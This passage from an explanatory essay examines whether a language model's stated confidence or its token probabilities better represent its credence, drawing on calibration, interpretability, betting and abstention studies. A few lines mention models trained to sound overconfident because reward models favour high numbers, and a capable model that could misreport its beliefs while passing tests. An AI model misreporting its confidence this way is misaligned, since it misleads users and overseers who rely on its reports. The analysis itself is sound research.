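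In another test, Kim and Kang replaced the answer with padding (meaningless filler tokens), and stated confidence stayed heavily skewed towards high ratings. This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who found that replacing the answer's tokens with an average reduced confidence to the lowest phrase. One explanation is that the model treats the average as a nonsensical answer and padding as no answer at all. A model could give nonsense low confidence and still be poor at judging plausible answers, as Kim and Kang found when they supplied the answers themselves.

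The models also differed in how informative their stated confidence was. In Seo and colleagues' tests, the AUROC before extra training was 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues may have found a mechanism for assessing answers partly because they studied a model whose ratings contained some information about correctness.

Training can make stated confidence depend more on the answer. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia questions, training them to rate the two answers differently. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.770 on trivia and from 0.508 to 0.692 on MMLU, which was not used in training. After training, the models also lowered their confidence when padding replaced the answer.

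Models may also respond to whether an answer is their own. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied questions on which Qwen2.5-3B was confident in a wrong answer and became much less confident when the correct one was substituted. The table shows how much each substitute answer lowered the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones, measured in raw scores (logits).

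| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the correct answer | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the new answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence depends on which answer it gave rather than on which answer is true. However, they had selected these questions because the correct answer lowered confidence, and had set aside others where it raised confidence. When they analyzed the set-aside questions separately, the ten most influential parts of the model were entirely different.

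The pattern also fits a first-order account. The model's own answer usually has a higher token probability than any substitute, so a readout of token probability would drop in all four substitutions. These substitutions therefore can't show whether the model prefers its own answer or just prefers probable answers.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested stated confidence at different points. Miao and Ungar asked for it before an answer existed, so the number could reflect only the question and the model's general habits, while the other studies supplied an answer. A model might start with high confidence, lower it for an obviously bad answer, and make only small distinctions among plausible ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest a related cause they call suggestibility, in which an unsure model tends to accept a claim simply because it appears in the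 prompt.

### Imitating how people express confidence

Models could state high confidence by default because of their training text, as Xiong and colleagues suggested. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for evidence of this in models with public training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number stated. They estimated each text's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar direction to training on the model's own reply.

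Xia and colleagues then compared every text about the content with every text about confidence. The content texts had more influence in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, 59% for OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B. They take the 44% figure as a sign that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty, but for the other two models, the content texts had more influence in most comparisons.

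The figures barely changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the reply, which they present as evidence that the method is robust. This also suggests that the method reveals little about why a model wrote "90%" instead of "60%". It is plausible that models state high, round numbers because they imitate people, but this experiment doesn't establish that. A model that imitates people could also be assessing its answer, since it could learn from them both which numbers to use and when to use the lower ones.

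### What would a separate assessment show about belief?

If a model assesses its answers separately from its token probabilities, that would explain how stated confidence can remain informative after RLHF has made those probabilities too high. The stated number still might not be a credence, because the assessment might measure how familiar a question seems, or how much an answer resembles those that raters approve of. Kumaran and colleagues' results establish that an internal signal influences the stated number, but not that the signal represents the chance of being right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines whether such a signal also guides a model's choices.

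A stated confidence produced by a first-order mechanism could also express belief. If a base model's token probabilities are calibrated, a stated number that repeated them would express the same degree of belief as those probabilities.

None of these experiments compares how a model computes stated confidence before and after RLHF. Kumaran and colleagues tested only tuned models. Miao and Ungar came closest, by applying steering directions from base models to the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama, this moved average stated confidence from 87.8% to as low as 11.4% or as high as 95.8%. The direction therefore still controls the stated number after tuning, but the test doesn't show whether the model bases that number on the same information as before. Xia and colleagues compared versions of the same models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checked answers. The later stages increased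 the relative influence of content texts in two models but not in the other two.

Repeating Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on successive versions of an open model such as OLMo 2 would help show where any distortion arises. If preference training raised the signal at the line break, it would have changed the model's assessment itself. If the signal stayed the same but the stated number rose, the distortion would lie in how the model puts the assessment into words, and correcting that last step might be enough.

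## Is a stated probability a better candidate for the model's credence?

The argument for treating a tuned model's stated probabilities as its credences usually starts from calibration. It has three premises:

1. A tuned model's token probabilities overstate how often its answers are right.
2. The probabilities it states match its accuracy better.
3. Whichever number matches accuracy better is the better carrier of the model's credence.

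The first premise is true of most tuned models. The second is true only for some models, questions and prompts. But the argument fails even where both are true, because the third premise is false.

An overconfident person still has credences. Suppose a gambler feels 90% sure of every horse he backs, and half of them lose. His credence is 0.9 even though his accuracy is 0.5, because 0.9 explains why he bets his rent money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, where they note that a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs.

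A calibrated number also need not be a credence, since a forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the same average confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, quote a warning from Lin, Hilton and Evans that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Temperature scaling raises a similar problem. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a group of answers and 70% of them are right, a temperature fitted using the correct answers will lower the reported probability to about 0.7, which is more useful to a reader but isn't the model's credence.

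Calibration can still be evidence about credence when there is an independent reason to expect the model's beliefs to be accurate. Pretraining provides one, since a base model lowers its loss by matching the frequencies in its training data. If a tuned model's probabilities are far from its accuracy, they may therefore misrepresent what it learned. But this evidence is indirect, and philosophers have other criteria for a credence.

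### What makes a number a credence?

In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) describes three views of what a credence is. It might be a theoretical posit that helps explain behavior, a basic state of mind, or a thought about probability. On the third view, a credence of 0.5 that a package has arrived is a belief that there is a 50% probability that it has arrived. Whichever view they take, philosophers commonly expect a credence to respond to evidence, fit with the person's other credences, and guide choices.

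Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), proposed measuring a degree of belief by the odds at which a person would bet. The ticket that pays a dollar if Astana is the capital uses this idea. Ramsey thought the method was sound but inexact, because people may enjoy or dislike gambling, value each extra dollar less than the last, or change their minds when someone offers a bet. Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, object that a person could have credences without being disposed to bet at all. They imagine a monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences about it. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't be defined as a disposition to bet, though bets can still be evidence of one. A language model might likewise have information about Kazakhstan but no stable preferences to base choices on.

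Betting also tests coherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts that language models will accept such bets. Stated confidence can be incoherent enough for this to happen. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, models' confidence in four rival answers added up to far more than 100%. If the total is 200%, a model could buy a ticket on each answer that pays one dollar if that answer is right. At prices matching its stated confidence, it would spend two dollars and get one back.

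The incoherence can also be slight. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes bets against the forecasts of 15 models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The average profit from betting against its answers was 0.2% of the money staked, and the profit reached 1% in only six of the 100 cases. Rounding could explain at most 0.005%, so it doesn't account for the incoherence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that coherence comes in degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

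A stated probability could also express a belief about something other than the model's own confidence. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. In an example Lennertz discusses, a mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. Amy knows that her evidence settles the question, so the probability given that evidence is either 0 or 1, but she can't work out which. She can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that the package has arrived while denying that the probability is 50%.

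Lennertz replies that Amy may accept 50% as a guide to action without believing it, and he uses this distinction to defend the view that credences are thoughts about probability. On that view, a model that writes "70%" is at least using the right kind of sentence to express a credence. If the view is wrong, "How sure are you?" and "What is the probability?" can have different correct answers, even though researchers use both to ask for confidence.

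### Two forecasters

Suppose a weather forecaster has to say each evening whether it will rain the next day, and her station counts how often she is right. Whenever her credence in rain is 0.7, she predicts rain, and if a colleague asks how sure she is, she says 70%. The frequency of her rain predictions on those evenings would suggest a credence of 1. Her stated 70% is the better guide, because each prediction shows only that she thinks rain is more likely than not.

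Another forecaster works for someone who likes confident employees. He says he is 99% sure it will rain, but he won't pay more than 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. In his case, the bets are a better guide to his credence than the probability he states.

A tuned model could resemble the first forecaster if its token probabilities are near 1 because one answer is the best to give, or the second if training rewarded it for sounding sure. Its answers and stated probabilities alone may not show which forecaster it resembles, since both can be overconfident for reasons unrelated to belief.

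Choices with varying stakes can help identify a model's credence. A forecaster who is 70% confident that an event will happen would pay up to about 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. Similarly, researchers can vary the gains and losses from a language model's decision, find the point at which its choice changes, and compare that point with the probability it states and with its token probabilities.

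### The case for explicit reports

Wagner and Abend favor stated probabilities for a reason that doesn't depend on how well calibrated those probabilities are. They analyze text as the product of an agent with beliefs and goals. The agent's answers will be as frequent as the events they describe only if its beliefs are correct and it chooses answers at random in proportion to those beliefs. As their coin example showed, an agent that wants to be accurate won't choose at random. But if someone asks it for the probability instead, it can be accurate by reporting the probability it believes.

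Wagner and Abend accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary training could improve. Removing the biases from token probabilities would instead require changing the training data or the loss. They also suggest having a model reason its way to a probability, for example by building a simple statistical model of the question.

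However, training also shapes which probability a model writes, and the most rewarded number need not be the accurate one. Suppose a model starts by writing "70%" in 80% of its replies and "99%" in the other 20%. If a reward model scores "99%" higher by 0.3 and β is 0.2, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of "99%" by exp(0.3/0.2), or about 4.5. The tuned model then writes "99%" in 53% of its replies. Leng and colleagues found that real reward models give higher scores to high numbers.

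Wagner and Abend's argument therefore applies to a model that has learned to report its uncertainty accurately, for example through training with a proper scoring rule. It shows that a stated probability can express uncertainty that an answer leaves out, but not that any particular chatbot reports its uncertainty accurately.

### What if a model writes 80% once and 60% the next time?

If a stated probability expresses a credence, that credence is the number the model writes, not the model's probability of writing it. But the number can vary between replies. For example, a model might give Astana a probability of 80% in half of its replies and 60% in the other half.

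Keeling and Street conclude from such cases that a single report can't directly reveal a credence, because which of several possible numbers the model writes depends on chance. They allow that many reports together might reveal one. If a model most often writes 95% and nearly all its other replies fall between 93% and 97%, its credence could plausibly be about 0.95. People's reports probably vary around their credences in a similar way.

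Keeling and Street add that the sampling settings must not distort the replies. A temperature close to zero makes a model write the same number almost every time, but this consistency comes from the setting, not the model's beliefs. They suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, without excluding unlikely tokens.

How to interpret the 80% and the 60% depends on the text before them. If the model writes the number immediately after the question, that text is the same in every reply, and so are the activations that produce the number. The replies differ only because the software drew different tokens, so they can't reflect two different beliefs that the model held before writing. The average, 0.7, is then a reasonable estimate of the model's credence, although the model might instead have no precise credence between 0.6 and 0.8.

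If the model reasons before stating a probability, its reasoning can differ between samples, and one sample may include a consideration that another misses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. They then sampled several stated probabilities after each piece.

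About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. The models' choices and stated probabilities also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. In such cases, 80% and 60% can be two credences, each belonging to a particular conversation. Wilder asks in a blog post whether we should attribute a belief to the model itself, the model with certain instructions, or the model with an entire conversation. The results suggest that the conversation matters, but choices were often still predictable from different reasoning about the same case, so a model's beliefs seem to be largely the same across conversations.

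### Credence from the probability of "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues define credence by token probabilities, though not by the probability of writing an answer. They consider how a model would reply to "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. They add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, A, and of all replies that disagree, D:

credence in p = A ÷ (A + D)

If a model gives 0.6 to replies that agree, 0.2 to replies that disagree and the rest to other replies, such as refusals, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p", which Hofweber and colleagues regard as partly a comment on the model's own state. They think such comments ought to match the model's credence, and including them in the definition would confuse the comments with the credence.

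Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model may have no beliefs at all. Truth is the standard for a belief, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. The standard for a base model's internal states is how well they help to predict text. Since the training text contradicts itself, a base model need not be consistent or obey the laws of probability. Training for truthfulness can change this, and Hofweber and colleagues count RLHF as such training when raters reward true answers. They acknowledge the objection that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

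On this account, calibration is a poor guide to credence. Base models often have the best-calibrated token probabilities but may have no beliefs that those probabilities could represent. A model can first acquire beliefs during RLHF, which often makes its token probabilities overconfident.

But the definition has a problem with tuned models, because Wagner and Abend's argument about accurate answers also applies to "yes" and "no". The table shows what could happen to a model that starts with coherent credences in three possible capitals, one of which must be correct. It uses the earlier rule for two answers, with β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for a correct "yes" or "no".

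| Possible capital | Credence before training | Probability of "yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Astana | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Almaty | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Shymkent | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 0.57 |

If the probabilities in the last column were the model's credences, it should be willing to sell one-dollar tickets on all the cities for a total of about 57 cents, even though it would certainly owe a dollar. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model has these credences and is irrational, because their definition deliberately doesn't require credences to be coherent. But if the model still bet according to the credences it had before training, predictions about its behavior based on the definition would be wrong. Hofweber and colleagues say their account covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers and would not work for a model that lies.

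Keeling and Street reject several definitions of this type, including one very close to Hofweber and colleagues'. They object that replies such as "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes too. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. Leaving out the hedged replies avoids the problem but discards information about how sure the model is. Different wordings of a question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ...", can also produce different probabilities for "Yes", so a definition has to choose one wording or explain how to combine the probabilities.

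Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that stated confidence, agreement among samples or token probabilities reliably track any credences models do have. They do not count models' reports about their own credences as evidence that those credences exist, because a model that imitates human writing could produce such reports without having credences.

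Keeling and Street's doubts depend partly on what they mean by a credence. They take researchers to be describing a real mental state that helps to cause behavior, so they want to know what mechanism connects that state to the probability a model states. The internal signal that Kumaran and colleagues later found might be part of such a mechanism. Keeling and Street contrast the mental-state view with a behaviorist one, common in economics, which treats a credence as a number that researchers infer from consistent choices. On the behaviorist view, the relevant evidence is whether a model's choices fit the probability it states.

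### Do models act on their confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares how well token probabilities and stated confidence predict whether a model will abstain from answering. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled token probability of each chosen option and separately asked the model how confident it was. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

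In all four models, both measures helped predict when the model would abstain, and each added information that the other lacked. This was true even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result is a problem for the third premise, because a less accurate number can still contain information about the model's choices that a more accurate one lacks. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes the same comparison on several sets of questions and reaches the conclusion in its title.

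To test whether confidence causes the choice, the researchers changed Gemma's activations. Pushing them towards low confidence made Gemma abstain on 66.5% of questions, while pushing them towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. But the researchers had found the high-confidence direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore include a tendency to choose or avoid the abstain option itself. The experiment shows that these activations control abstention, but not that they represent the chance of being right.

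The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its scaled token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Someone with a credence of 80% who followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%. GPT-4o's scaled token probabilities influenced its choices, but not in the way that credences of the same size would. It may have been unusually reluctant to risk mistakes, or the scaled probability may not have matched its credence.

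Yamin and colleagues designed a test that doesn't assume a model's preferences. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, the model diagnosed the patient as having or not having the illness, or declined to decide. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

If the stated probability is the model's credence, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each patient in a group. If 45% of those it diagnoses as ill really are, compared with 25% of the others, its diagnoses contain information that the stated probability lacks. The model should also become more likely to diagnose illness as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if it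 behaves like some nearly rational agent whose credence is the stated probability.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained information about the illness that its stated probabilities did not. The amount varied. The middle column of the table gives the average reduction in squared error when a prediction of the illness used the model's choice as well as its stated probability.

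| Model | Reduction in error from adding the choice | Tasks where choices clearly rose with stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. In the last column, the results for six of the seven remaining combinations were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the requirement.

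Yamin and colleagues also calibrated the stated probabilities and repeated the first test, but all 16 combinations still failed. So even after calibration, the probabilities did not fully capture what guided the choices. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a stated probability was a credence either, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Smolin and Wilder used a wider range of choices. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of up to 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision. They then tested whether a single degree of belief, inferred for each case, could predict the model's other responses.

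For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could predict responses well enough to rank pairs of them correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. A single stated probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that they got from all the other responses together. For weaker models, a stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other responses, and those models' choices were also less consistent with one another.

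Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. In the kidney example, a model might be told to recommend a test if the probability of disease is above 33%, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result should switch at the same credence in all three versions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this, while weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet. This could reflect caution about betting, so it doesn't prove that the weaker models lacked credences.

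These results are the best evidence that a stated probability can work as a credence, at least in capable models. But the probabilities were about patients, players and experiments, whereas most calibration studies test the model's confidence that its own answer is right. The method also used the stated probability to set the scale of the inferred belief, so some agreement between the two was built in.

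Other studies disagree about whether models act on confidence in their own performance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that models' decisions to accept contracts were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence when the penalty is 9, and only above 99% when it is 100.

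Those models would have earned more by following a simple rule based on their stated confidence, so the stated numbers contained useful information that the models didn't apply. A habit of answering could explain this, since chatbots usually receive questions that someone wants answered. In the abstention experiments, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, despite instructions to be careful. A strong habit can prevent such tests from revealing a model's credence, just as the monk's lack of preferences prevents them from revealing his.

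Smolin and Wilder did not compare stated probabilities with the token probabilities of answers, and none of these studies compared a model's choices before and after RLHF. Applying their test to one model before and after RLHF, with both measures as predictors of its choices, would address the question more directly. If RLHF raised the token probabilities but the model still switched decisions at the same stated probability, the stated number would be the better candidate for its credence. If the stated number rose too while the decisions stayed the same, the model would resemble the forecaster with the demanding employer, and its choices would be a better guide to its credence than either number.
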